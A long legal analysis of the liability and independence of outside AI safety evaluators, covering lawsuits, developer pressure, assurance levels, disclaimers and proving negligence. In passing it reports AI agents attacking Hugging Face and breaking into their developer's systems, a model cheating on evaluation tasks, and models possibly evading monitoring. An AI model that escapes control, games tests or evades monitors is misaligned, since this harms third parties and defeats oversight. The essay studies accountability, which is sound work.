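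Even if X loses, the ruling may protect an embedded evaluator less than it protects CCDH. X's terms restricted how users could collect posts, but the advertisers left because of what CCDH wrote about those posts. A confidentiality agreement restricts publication, so a loss caused by publication follows more directly from the breach. Cohen, similarly, lost his job because the newspapers printed what they had promised not to print. The nonprofit would answer that Cohen was not seeking damages for harm to his reputation, whereas the developer's customer left because it now thought the model was dangerous. That is a good answer, but the developer could also claim losses unrelated to its reputation, such as the cost of replacing a safeguard whose workings the report had revealed.

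The Knight First Amendment Institute and three other civil liberties groups made the broader argument to the courts that using terms of service to shut down research in the public interest violates public policy. If courts accepted it, this argument would particularly help outside testers of AI models, who often have to get round a model's safeguards to find out whether they work. A developer's terms may forbid this.

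The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. An evaluator that reads files open to its own login and then publishes something unwelcome has the same defence. But the Court left open whether a written policy alone can put a file off limits, and an evaluator with a company laptop could come across many files that only a policy protects.

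Breyer dismissed X's claim under the Act because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the Act covers. X had mainly pointed to the cost of its internal investigation. A developer would have a stronger claim if an evaluator damaged its systems, which is a real possibility when testing whether AI agents can break out of them.

American protections also do not bind foreign courts. X is suing Media Matters, another watchdog that published criticism of the company, in Ireland and Singapore. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the Irish suit concerns an allegedly defamatory article. In Ireland, the publisher normally has to prove that its statement was true. A California judge had ordered X to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. Media Matters said it had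 spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Under a 2010 federal law, American courts will not enforce a foreign libel award that falls short of First Amendment standards, but the law does not refund the cost of defending the foreign case or protect assets abroad.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

A developer can generally stop working with an evaluator without proving anything or giving a reason. It can decline to renew an agreement, offer three days of testing instead of ten, or invite a friendlier group next time. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio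 that evaluators had said they had to be careful because they wanted developers to let them back in. She asked what they were leaving unsaid as a result.

Saurous is the more useful witness, because he was describing his own field at some risk to his employer's interests, while Bauer-Kahan was passing on what unnamed evaluators had told her. His remark also shows that turning down fees does not remove the pressure, since METR still needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish dependence on money from dependence on access. They treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so. They also cite earlier work arguing that researchers who rely on companies' infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that could make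 them lose access, even if nobody censors them.

None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a report, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two months later Anthropic gave METR some of the widest access any evaluator has had, and OpenAI told CNBC that its coming work with evaluators would build on its collaboration with both groups. A well-known evaluator's reputation for frankness can help a developer that wants the public to believe the next report, but a little-known firm with one large client has less bargaining power.

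Developers can also put pressure on employees who talk to evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts and a different one from Wang. She said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT staff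 to remove.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described publicly. The company told NPR, in an article republished by KJZZ, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. The Associated Press noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company did not specify what they had done. METR declined to comment.

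Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish without exposing private employment matters. It cited the contact with METR, but Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to abandon outside evaluation. That has not happened so far, and the company announced its embedded assessors on 16 November.

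The dismissals could still make evaluators' work harder, whoever is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid their employer would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee with that fear has a reason not to tell an evaluator which log to open. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Such rules would help evaluators too. An evaluator that persuades an employee to hand over material without permission could face a claim for inducing a breach of contract, like the one X brought over Brandwatch. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) protects people who publish information of public concern that someone else obtained illegally, but only if they took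 no part in obtaining it.

### How unequal are the risks?

If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer might sue. It is rich, has lawyers on staff, holds the evidence and can point to a cancelled contract as a loss. The people harmed by a report that is too lenient are less likely to sue, because they are scattered and may never learn that the evaluator made a mistake. An evaluator that thinks only about its own legal safety will be tempted to soften its criticism.

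The court record suggests that this temptation comes more from the cost of being sued than from the chance of losing. Bose and ONY lost their cases, X lost the first round, and Suzuki settled for no money. But Consumers Union spent eight years on the Suzuki litigation. If a defence cost the nonprofit $3 million, it would lose 15% of its assets even if it won, unless it could recover its fees.

Developers also have reasons not to sue. No leading AI developer appears to have taken a safety evaluator to court over its findings. A developer that claimed a report was false would have to let the evaluator's lawyers look for evidence that the report was true, starting with the incident logs. The developer would also find it harder to recruit credible evaluators afterwards. A contract claim carries less risk of exposing damaging evidence, because the report's accuracy matters less and the developer's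 lawyers can try to keep the logs out of the case.

Lenient reports also carry legal risk. The hospital patients in the original example could win enough to ruin the nonprofit. After a visible disaster, lawyers will look for anyone who vouched for the model, and a single claim against an evaluator could cost far more than defending a weak defamation suit.

The biggest difference between overly harsh and overly lenient mistakes is how often anyone discovers them. The developer will read every critical report line by line against the underlying evidence and will complain about any error, probably within days. Nobody outside the company can check a favourable report in the same way, and the developer has little reason to point out that an evaluator was too kind. Most overly favourable reports will also never lead to an accident, because a model can be riskier than its evaluator thought and still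 do no serious harm. An evaluator can therefore be too lenient for years without hearing a complaint.

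## How far do scope limits and caveats protect the attester?

An evaluator can state in a favourable report which evidence it did not examine or could not see. This statement, called a *scope limitation*, helps readers decide how far to trust the verdict, and the evaluator can point to it if one of them sues. It protects the evaluator less against people who never read it, such as hospital patients.

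### How accountants express confidence

Accountants vouch for more than company accounts, such as carbon emissions or compliance with a law. Many follow an international standard, ISAE 3000, while American firms follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Both set two levels of confidence. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute, and requires enough testing to support a positive opinion. *Limited assurance* requires less work, often mainly questioning staff and comparing figures. Accountants can also do *agreed-upon procedures*, in which they carry out checks that the client has accepted and report the results without drawing any conclusion.

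The table shows roughly what a firm might write about whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

| Type of report | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer complied with its framework in all material respects" |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not comply in all material respects" |
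| Agreed-upon procedures | "We opened 40 incident logs. In 38 of them, staff had recorded a response within a day" |
| Qualified opinion | "Except for the possible effects of the logs we could not examine, in our opinion the developer complied" |
| Adverse opinion | "In our opinion, the developer did not comply" |
| Disclaimed opinion | "We could not obtain enough evidence, so we express no opinion" |

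"Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision. An accountant who cannot get some of the evidence qualifies the opinion if the gap affects only part of the subject, and disclaims it if the gap could undermine the whole.

An accountant could not have issued the nonprofit's statement that the withheld material supports a "low risk" conclusion, although it sounds like reasonable assurance. Both sets of standards require suitable criteria, which must be definite enough for different practitioners to reach similar results. A written safety framework might qualify, but "low risk" does not until someone defines "low". An accountant in the nonprofit's position also could not have dealt with the incident logs by issuing a qualified opinion, because those are for evidence the accountant could not obtain, and the nonprofit could have opened the logs at any time.

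Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without a good reason, and they cite two auditing standards as precedents. Their proposal is harsher than those standards, under which an auditor that cannot get the evidence should generally qualify or disclaim its opinion.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose also match the strength of a conclusion to the work behind it:

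- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** A small team tests one system for a few weeks or months and largely accepts what the company tells it. It might report that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. It could miss abilities that are hard to draw out of the model, and any deliberate concealment.
- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Auditors spend months on internal documents, sample logs and interviews across several teams. They might confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and that it followed its release procedure. They could miss problems outside their sample and sophisticated fraud.
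- **AAL-3, high assurance.** Several auditors work with full access for years and might confirm that the company has hidden no large training run. They could still miss deception that relied on tampered monitoring or collusion.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Several teams monitor the company continuously, using records that reveal tampering, and could vouch for it even if it tried hard to cheat. Only wholly new methods of evasion should escape them.

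Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 engagement might cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call the uncertainty in these figures very high. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards.

They also warn about *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about what it examined. The auditor may test the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally, or the developer may loosen a filter the week after the test. Findings should therefore state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions fail. That would also help the nonprofit legally, because a reader three years later has much less reason to rely on a statement with an expiry condition.

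A label such as "AAL-1" has no legal force. It would help a court decide how much reliance was reasonable, but only if readers knew that AAL-1 was the lowest of four levels, and a hospital manager who sees the word "assurance" might not know this.

### What published AI reviews disclose

Four published reviews show how AI evaluators describe the limits of their work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concern *sabotage risk*, Anthropic's term for the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The third, a June post by METR (2026), evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reports on the Hugging Face attack.

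| Review | What the reviewers did not see or verify | Who set the scope | How firm the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The accuracy of Anthropic's computing estimates | Anthropic asked for comments on its argument and redactions; METR chose its follow-up questions | Agrees that the risk is very low, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Convincing evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities | Anthropic supplied its report; METR chose its follow-up questions | Agrees that the risk is "very low but not negligible", but is uncertain about one of four key claims |
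| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal systems it would need to check whether models are learning to evade monitoring | METR concentrated on the model's abilities; OpenAI supplied the access | Calls none of its measurements robust, but believes the model is below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement |
| Wijk and colleagues on Hugging Face | A small share of the agents' activity; they also could not run the main model involved | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI | Gives preliminary answers |

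For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reviewer that accepted the first answer would have repeated a mistake.

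METR's review of Opus 4.6 agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but expressed considerable doubt about the evidence. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do a junior researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought the model could do the job within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Readers can see from this caveat that some of METR's confidence came from public use, which is not available as evidence for an unreleased model.

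Both reviews use the words "we agree", a positive form that accountants reserve for reasonable assurance, although much of the work consisted of reading documents and questioning the company. The detailed lists of issues show how qualified the agreement is. A company that read only the summary could argue that METR sounded more certain than its work justified, but METR would reply that the summary of the Opus 4.6 review also mentions weak claims and possible undetected misbehaviour.

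METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post contains the plainest warning, telling readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A company that bought access because of that post would have trouble persuading a court that its reliance was reasonable.

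Developers can also narrow a review before it starts. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether criminals could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses, OpenAI treated recommendations as in scope only if, among other things, it could implement them within 14 business days. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so a reader would learn little from the investigation about whether OpenAI is now secure.

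Disclosing a gap in the evidence sometimes helps to close it. Wijk and colleagues initially worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set of 1,196 records. They estimated that they then had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.

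They could publish these limits because OpenAI had agreed from the start to let them describe the work's scope and terms in general language. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Without such an agreement, an evaluator might have its caveats redacted along with the confidential information. An evaluator also needs to know which text it is vouching for. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report and directed readers to its review of the first, which it had assessed as originally received. It expected the public version to resemble the second, though not necessarily word for word.

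Other people may describe a review without its limits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 2025 work simply as "an independent review". That label is fair, but it omits that METR had interviewed one employee to check the company's answers. Journalists covering GPT-5.6 Sol reported METR's caveats more fully. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* passed on METR's warning about the figures, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained how the choice of scoring rule changed them.

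In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, although nearly all the records the investigators read came from the later dates. That error is minor, but if a developer's sales brochure left out the nonprofit's sentence about unopened logs, customers could rely on a verdict the nonprofit never gave. The nonprofit could reduce this risk with a contract term requiring the developer to quote the limits whenever it cites the conclusion.

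### When a disclaimer defeats a reader's claim

In the leading British case on careless statements, a disclaimer protected the bank that made the statement. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was booking advertisements on credit for a client called Easipower. It asked, through its own bank, whether Easipower could pay. Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, replied "without responsibility" that the company was good for its ordinary business engagements. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

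In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that an adviser can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on the advice, even without a contract between them. The duty depends on the adviser having taken responsibility for the advice, and Heller won because it had expressly disclaimed that responsibility.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, the bank sued a borrower's auditors, who had not disclaimed responsibility. The bank said the auditors knew that the loan terms required the borrower to send the bank its audited accounts. In 2002 a Scottish judge allowed the claim to proceed, treating the absence of a disclaimer as one sign that the auditors might have accepted responsibility. Appeal judges agreed in 2005. Neither ruling decided whether the audit was careless.

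In 2003 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales recommended that auditors include a paragraph stating that they accept responsibility only to the client company and its shareholders as a body. In *Barclays Bank v. Grant Thornton* (2015), the High Court in London held that a similar paragraph defeated a bank's claim, because the wording was clear and a large bank could be expected to read and understand it.

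Such a paragraph suits an auditor whose legal task is to report to shareholders. It would be odd in a statement that the nonprofit publishes to inform the public, because the nonprofit would be telling everyone outside the developer to ignore its verdict.

British legislation also lets a court disregard an unreasonable disclaimer of liability for financial loss. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on such a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The buyer had paid for the valuation through her lender, and buyers like her could not easily afford a second one. A small business buying access to an AI model similarly cannot get its own review of the withheld evidence. But it has not paid for the nonprofit's review, and it can choose not to buy access.

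American courts mostly ask whether a disclaimer made the claimant's reliance unreasonable. Standard wording may not be enough. In *Abu Dhabi*, Judge Scheindlin rejected the rating agencies' argument that they were protected because the sales documents described ratings as opinions and not recommendations to buy. A warning that names the missing evidence protects the attester better, because the reader cannot easily claim to have believed that the attester had seen it.

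### When an opinion hides how little lies behind it

Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under section 11. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful will normally assume it looked into the question seriously, so the statement could still mislead them if the company had never consulted a lawyer.

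The Court limited this rule. A speaker need not disclose every fact that weighs against an opinion, because readers know that opinions involve weighing evidence. Claimants must identify particular facts about the basis of the opinion whose omission made it misleading, and courts must read the opinion together with any hedges and disclaimers around it. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

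*Omnicare* is a securities case, so it would not directly govern the company's claim for its $40 million. But the Court drew on older tort law, so a judge could apply the same reasoning to the nonprofit, whose readers would assume that its staff had opened the most relevant records. The nonprofit could correct that assumption by writing "We did not open the incident logs," but not by writing "Our review had limitations," which is true of every review.

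### Why the patients can still sue

A disclaimer can defeat a reader's claim because it shows that the attester refused responsibility towards that reader, or because it made the reader's reliance unreasonable. The patients never saw or agreed to the disclaimer. Their claim under section 324A rests on a careless safety check, and telling customers that the logs had not been opened would not have made the check more careful. In Britain, legislation prevents a business from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

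Factual caveats can still weaken the patients' claims indirectly. Suppose the nonprofit agreed with the developer beforehand to read only the risk report. It could then argue that it never undertook to check the logs, much as Underwriters' Laboratories argued in *Dekens* that it had never undertaken to protect repairers from asbestos. That argument fails if the nonprofit agreed to review all the withheld material and mentioned the logs only in its final statement. The sentence about the logs would then read more like an admission that it hadn't done all the agreed work than a limit on what it had agreed to do.

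A caveat may also weaken the patients' claim against the nonprofit. If the hospital bought the model after reading that nobody had opened the logs, the patients would struggle to show under section 311 that it had reasonably relied on the nonprofit, and the hospital would look more responsible for the injury. The words "we accept no liability" alone would not have this effect, because they give the hospital no new information about the model.

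### Three versions of the nonprofit's statement

The nonprofit could have described the same work in three ways:

- **Unqualified:** "We reviewed the withheld material, and it supports the developer's conclusion that the risk is low."
- **Specific:** "We read the unredacted risk report. We had access to one set of incident logs and did not open it. Nothing we read contradicted the developer's conclusion that the risk is low, but a serious incident in those logs could change our view."
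- **Vague:** "Our review was subject to limitations of time and access. The material appeared broadly consistent with the developer's conclusion. Readers should not rely on this statement."

The unqualified version is the easiest to use and the riskiest to sign, because it implies that the staff saw everything that mattered. The company would still have to satisfy section 552 or prove fraud. The patients' case would also be strongest under this version, because the hospital would have no warning.

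With the specific version, the company could hardly claim that the nonprofit had hidden the gap. The company could ask the developer about the logs, demand a warranty or buy a different model. The wording also resembles limited assurance, which better suits the amount of work the nonprofit did. AB 1405 would require this kind of disclosure in a covered audit. The patients could quote the sentence about the logs as proof of an omission, but they could probably have proved that from the access records anyway. The nonprofit would still need a good reason for not opening the logs, and whoever drafted the sentence would have a strong incentive to open them before publishing.

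Readers of the vague version cannot tell whether the nonprofit skipped one set of logs or half the evidence, so they do not know what to ask the developer. The instruction not to rely on the attestation would help against a claim by a large company, especially in Britain, but an American court might treat it as standard wording. The instruction would do little against claims by the patients. A lawyer who thought only about claims from readers might still recommend the vague version, and greater liability could push more attesters towards such defensive wording.

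## How could carelessness be proved when the evidence is secret?

In the original version of the example, the nonprofit never opened the incident logs, and agents running on the model later disabled a hospital system. The injured patients would have to prove that the nonprofit was careless in reviewing documents that the developer keeps secret. American courts can force a company to hand over much secret evidence, but usually only after a claimant has filed a suit and a judge has let it proceed.

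### Finding out whom to sue

The patients may not know which model injured them. Law professor Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that after the July attack, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them. OpenAI came forward five days later. Weil sees no practical obstacle to suing OpenAI, because it identified itself, documented its decision to weaken the models' safeguards and can afford to pay, but he thinks carelessness would still be hard to prove.

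Even after the patients learn who the developer is, they have no reason to suspect the nonprofit, because its three pages don't mention the unopened logs. A former employee might tell them, or the developer might, since its servers probably record who opened each file. If the patients sue the developer, it will want to blame the nonprofit so that the nonprofit pays part of the damages, unless the developer is relying on the favourable review as proof of its own care.

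The patients must then file a complaint detailed enough to reach *discovery*, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. In federal court, the facts in the complaint must make the claim plausible, under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). California's state courts accept fairly general allegations of negligence but usually require specifics about a misrepresentation, which gives the patients a reason to stress the careless safety check (section 324A) over the false statement (section 311).

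Claimants without inside knowledge can allege facts "on information and belief", meaning they have grounds to think the facts are true but cannot yet prove them. California did this when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The patients could not issue subpoenas before suing, so they would start with even less information.

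An anti-SLAPP motion by the nonprofit would normally freeze discovery, though a judge can allow specific document requests if the patients show good cause. Federal courts in California generally don't apply the freeze when the motion challenges the claimant's evidence.

The patients' best way around this obstacle is probably to sue the developer first. California lets claimants sue unnamed "Doe" defendants and name them once they learn the facts that make them liable. The patients could get the access records from the developer, see that nobody at the nonprofit opened the logs, and then add the nonprofit. The court would treat the nonprofit as a defendant from the start, which matters because California normally allows only two years to sue over an injury.

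### Getting the documents

The developer will object that the logs and the unredacted risk report are trade secrets. California law lets a company withhold a trade secret in court unless this would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre wanted the formula for its rubber. The California Court of Appeal refused because they had not shown that they needed the formula to prove their case. The patients could easily show that they need the logs, since their whole claim is that the nonprofit should have read them. They would find it harder to show that they need the model's training methods.

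When a judge does order disclosure, a *protective order* usually limits who can see the documents and how they can use them. Under the strictest orders, only the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts can see them, so the patients might never see the logs. This works well enough in ordinary trade-secret disputes, but in AI evaluation, anyone expert enough to interpret the logs probably works for a developer or hopes to, and an expert who has read one company's secrets may become unwelcome at another.

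Courts have already ordered AI companies to hand over large numbers of sensitive records. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. A request for one model's incident logs would be smaller, though the logs might reveal security weaknesses that ordinary conversations don't.

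A judge who doubts a claim of secrecy can read the documents privately before deciding, but few judges could tell from raw logs whether an agent had sabotaged its monitoring or just crashed. Judges can appoint their own experts to help. In 1996 the federal judge overseeing thousands of breast-implant suits appointed four independent scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not show a link between silicone implants and diseases of the immune system. A similar panel could read the logs and report what the logs contained without publishing them. Judges rarely appoint experts, partly because the expert's opinion can in effect decide the case.

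The federal government could block disclosure altogether by claiming the *state secrets privilege*, which protects evidence whose release would endanger national security. A developer cannot claim the privilege, but the government might do so if, for example, the logs described an unrepaired flaw in a military network. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in a bomber crash wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the report even though the justices had not read it. When a victim's daughter obtained the declassified report in 2000, she found evidence of poor maintenance and little that looked secret, but a federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case. Judges would therefore probably defer heavily to the government in the patients' case.

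In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit listed companies, and its inspectors may find serious faults in an audit that investors later sue over. Under section 105(b)(5) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, claimants cannot obtain what the board prepares or receives for an inspection, unless it comes out in a public proceeding. The board publishes part of its findings but doesn't name the companies whose audits it criticises. The secrecy encourages firms to be candid with inspectors. Claimants can generally still get the auditor's original working papers, but they have to find the faults themselves.

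The Illinois exemption for AI audit papers is weaker because it does not by itself stop a subpoena. If a future law gave AI auditors the protection of section 105(b)(5), a state inspector could find that the nonprofit had skipped the logs but be unable to tell the patients' lawyers.

Working papers may also be missing, because the developer banned copying or the nonprofit threw its notes away. AB 1405's ten-year retention rule would help if the review was a covered audit. Otherwise, a court could let the jury infer that the missing notes would have hurt the nonprofit's case. For lost electronic records, though, a federal court can do this only if the nonprofit meant to deprive the patients of them. The developer's access records would therefore be especially valuable, because they don't depend on what the nonprofit kept.

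### What would a careful evaluator have done?

If the patients prove that nobody opened the logs, the nonprofit may reply that evaluators often leave material unread. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic American case on whether following an industry's usual practice is a defence. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges along the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the weather forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter.

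The tugs' owner was liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. But Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the federal appeal court's opinion, thought there was no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not. He wrote that the owners who thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack". He added that even a universal custom would not be a complete defence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

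Hand's reasoning weakens the nonprofit's position, because if METR or Apollo routinely asks for raw records and checks them, a court could hold other evaluators to that practice before most of them adopt it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can acquire legal force in the same way. A claimant could cite AEF-1's guidance on testing time as evidence of reasonable practice, even against an evaluator that never adopted the standard.

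Courts usually let doctors' professional custom settle what care requires, and the nonprofit might ask for the same deference. Its argument is weak while the field has no licence and little settled custom. Even doctors sometimes fail with this defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye specialists liable for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the disease could blind her.

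Hand later turned this kind of comparison into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that reading the logs would have cost the nonprofit $10,000 in staff time, and that the patients' injuries come to $60 million. Under the formula, the nonprofit was careless if the chance that reading the logs would prevent those injuries was greater than $10,000 ÷ $60 million, or 1 in 6,000. That threshold is low, but the same argument applies to every other file the nonprofit skipped, and reading 300 similar files would have cost $3 million. A fair jury would have to ask whether reading these logs was a better use of limited time than reading the other files, and a label such as "incidents" would suggest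 that it was.

The patients' case would get stronger as searching logs gets cheaper. If AI agents can search thousands of logs overnight, an evaluator has less excuse for not opening them. But an evaluator that relies on agents has to check their work, since the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack found the agents' judgment much worse than a human researcher's. Nobody yet knows how much checking a court would expect.

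Evaluators disagree about many harder questions, such as how to draw out a model's hidden abilities and how much danger a test result implies. Weil observes that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals they intended. The patients would therefore struggle to prove that a careful evaluator would have called the model dangerous. They should focus instead on how the evaluator did the work, because evaluators who disagree about what a log means can still agree that someone should read it before vouching for its contents.

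An evaluator can also be careless in how it words its conclusions. A careful evaluator given only four days by the developer might still miss the logs, but it would not publish a confident verdict on everything the developer had withheld. Time pressure is therefore a better excuse for gaps in the work than for overconfidence.

The patients would normally need an expert witness to explain what competent evaluators do. Courts make an exception where carelessness is obvious to ordinary people, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Leaving a file unopened comes fairly close to being that obvious if the nonprofit claimed to have reviewed all the withheld material, but a cautious lawyer would hire an expert anyway. CalMatters reports that the experts who advised California in November also want official standards for AI safety, security and transparency. Such standards could give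 juries a firmer basis for judging carelessness than the opinions of competing witnesses.

### Can the accident itself be proof?

*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone is careless. The claimant must normally show that the accident was of a kind that doesn't usually happen without carelessness, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

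The patients would probably fail on both points against the nonprofit. Weil argues that OpenAI's precautions before the July attack were not obviously careless, but its agents escaped anyway. If models can cause serious harm despite reasonable care, an accident alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. The developer also controlled the model, while the nonprofit only read documents about it.

The patients' best precedent is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the California Supreme Court required all of them to explain their conduct. The patients could argue that they are equally helpless and that the developer and the nonprofit hold all the evidence between them. But everyone in *Ybarra* had some responsibility for an unconscious patient's body, and the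 nonprofit never had similar responsibility for the hospital's patients. Courts have also been reluctant to extend *Ybarra*.

### Would a correct report have prevented the harm?

The patients must also prove that carelessness made a difference. If the hospital bought the model after reading the statement, they have to show that:

1. the logs contained a warning that a careful reader would have recognised;
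2. the nonprofit would then have published a different verdict;
3. the hospital would not have bought the model;
4. the hospital would have avoided a similar accident with whatever it bought instead.

In a civil case, the patients must show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the patients should lose even though each step is probable. Juries rarely multiply probabilities like this, but the nonprofit's lawyers can get the same effect by attacking each step in turn.

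Documents can considerably improve the patients' odds. A hospital purchasing policy that forbids buying any model with an unfavourable outside review would nearly prove the third step. The patients could try to prove the second with an earlier case in which the nonprofit changed its verdict after finding similar incidents.

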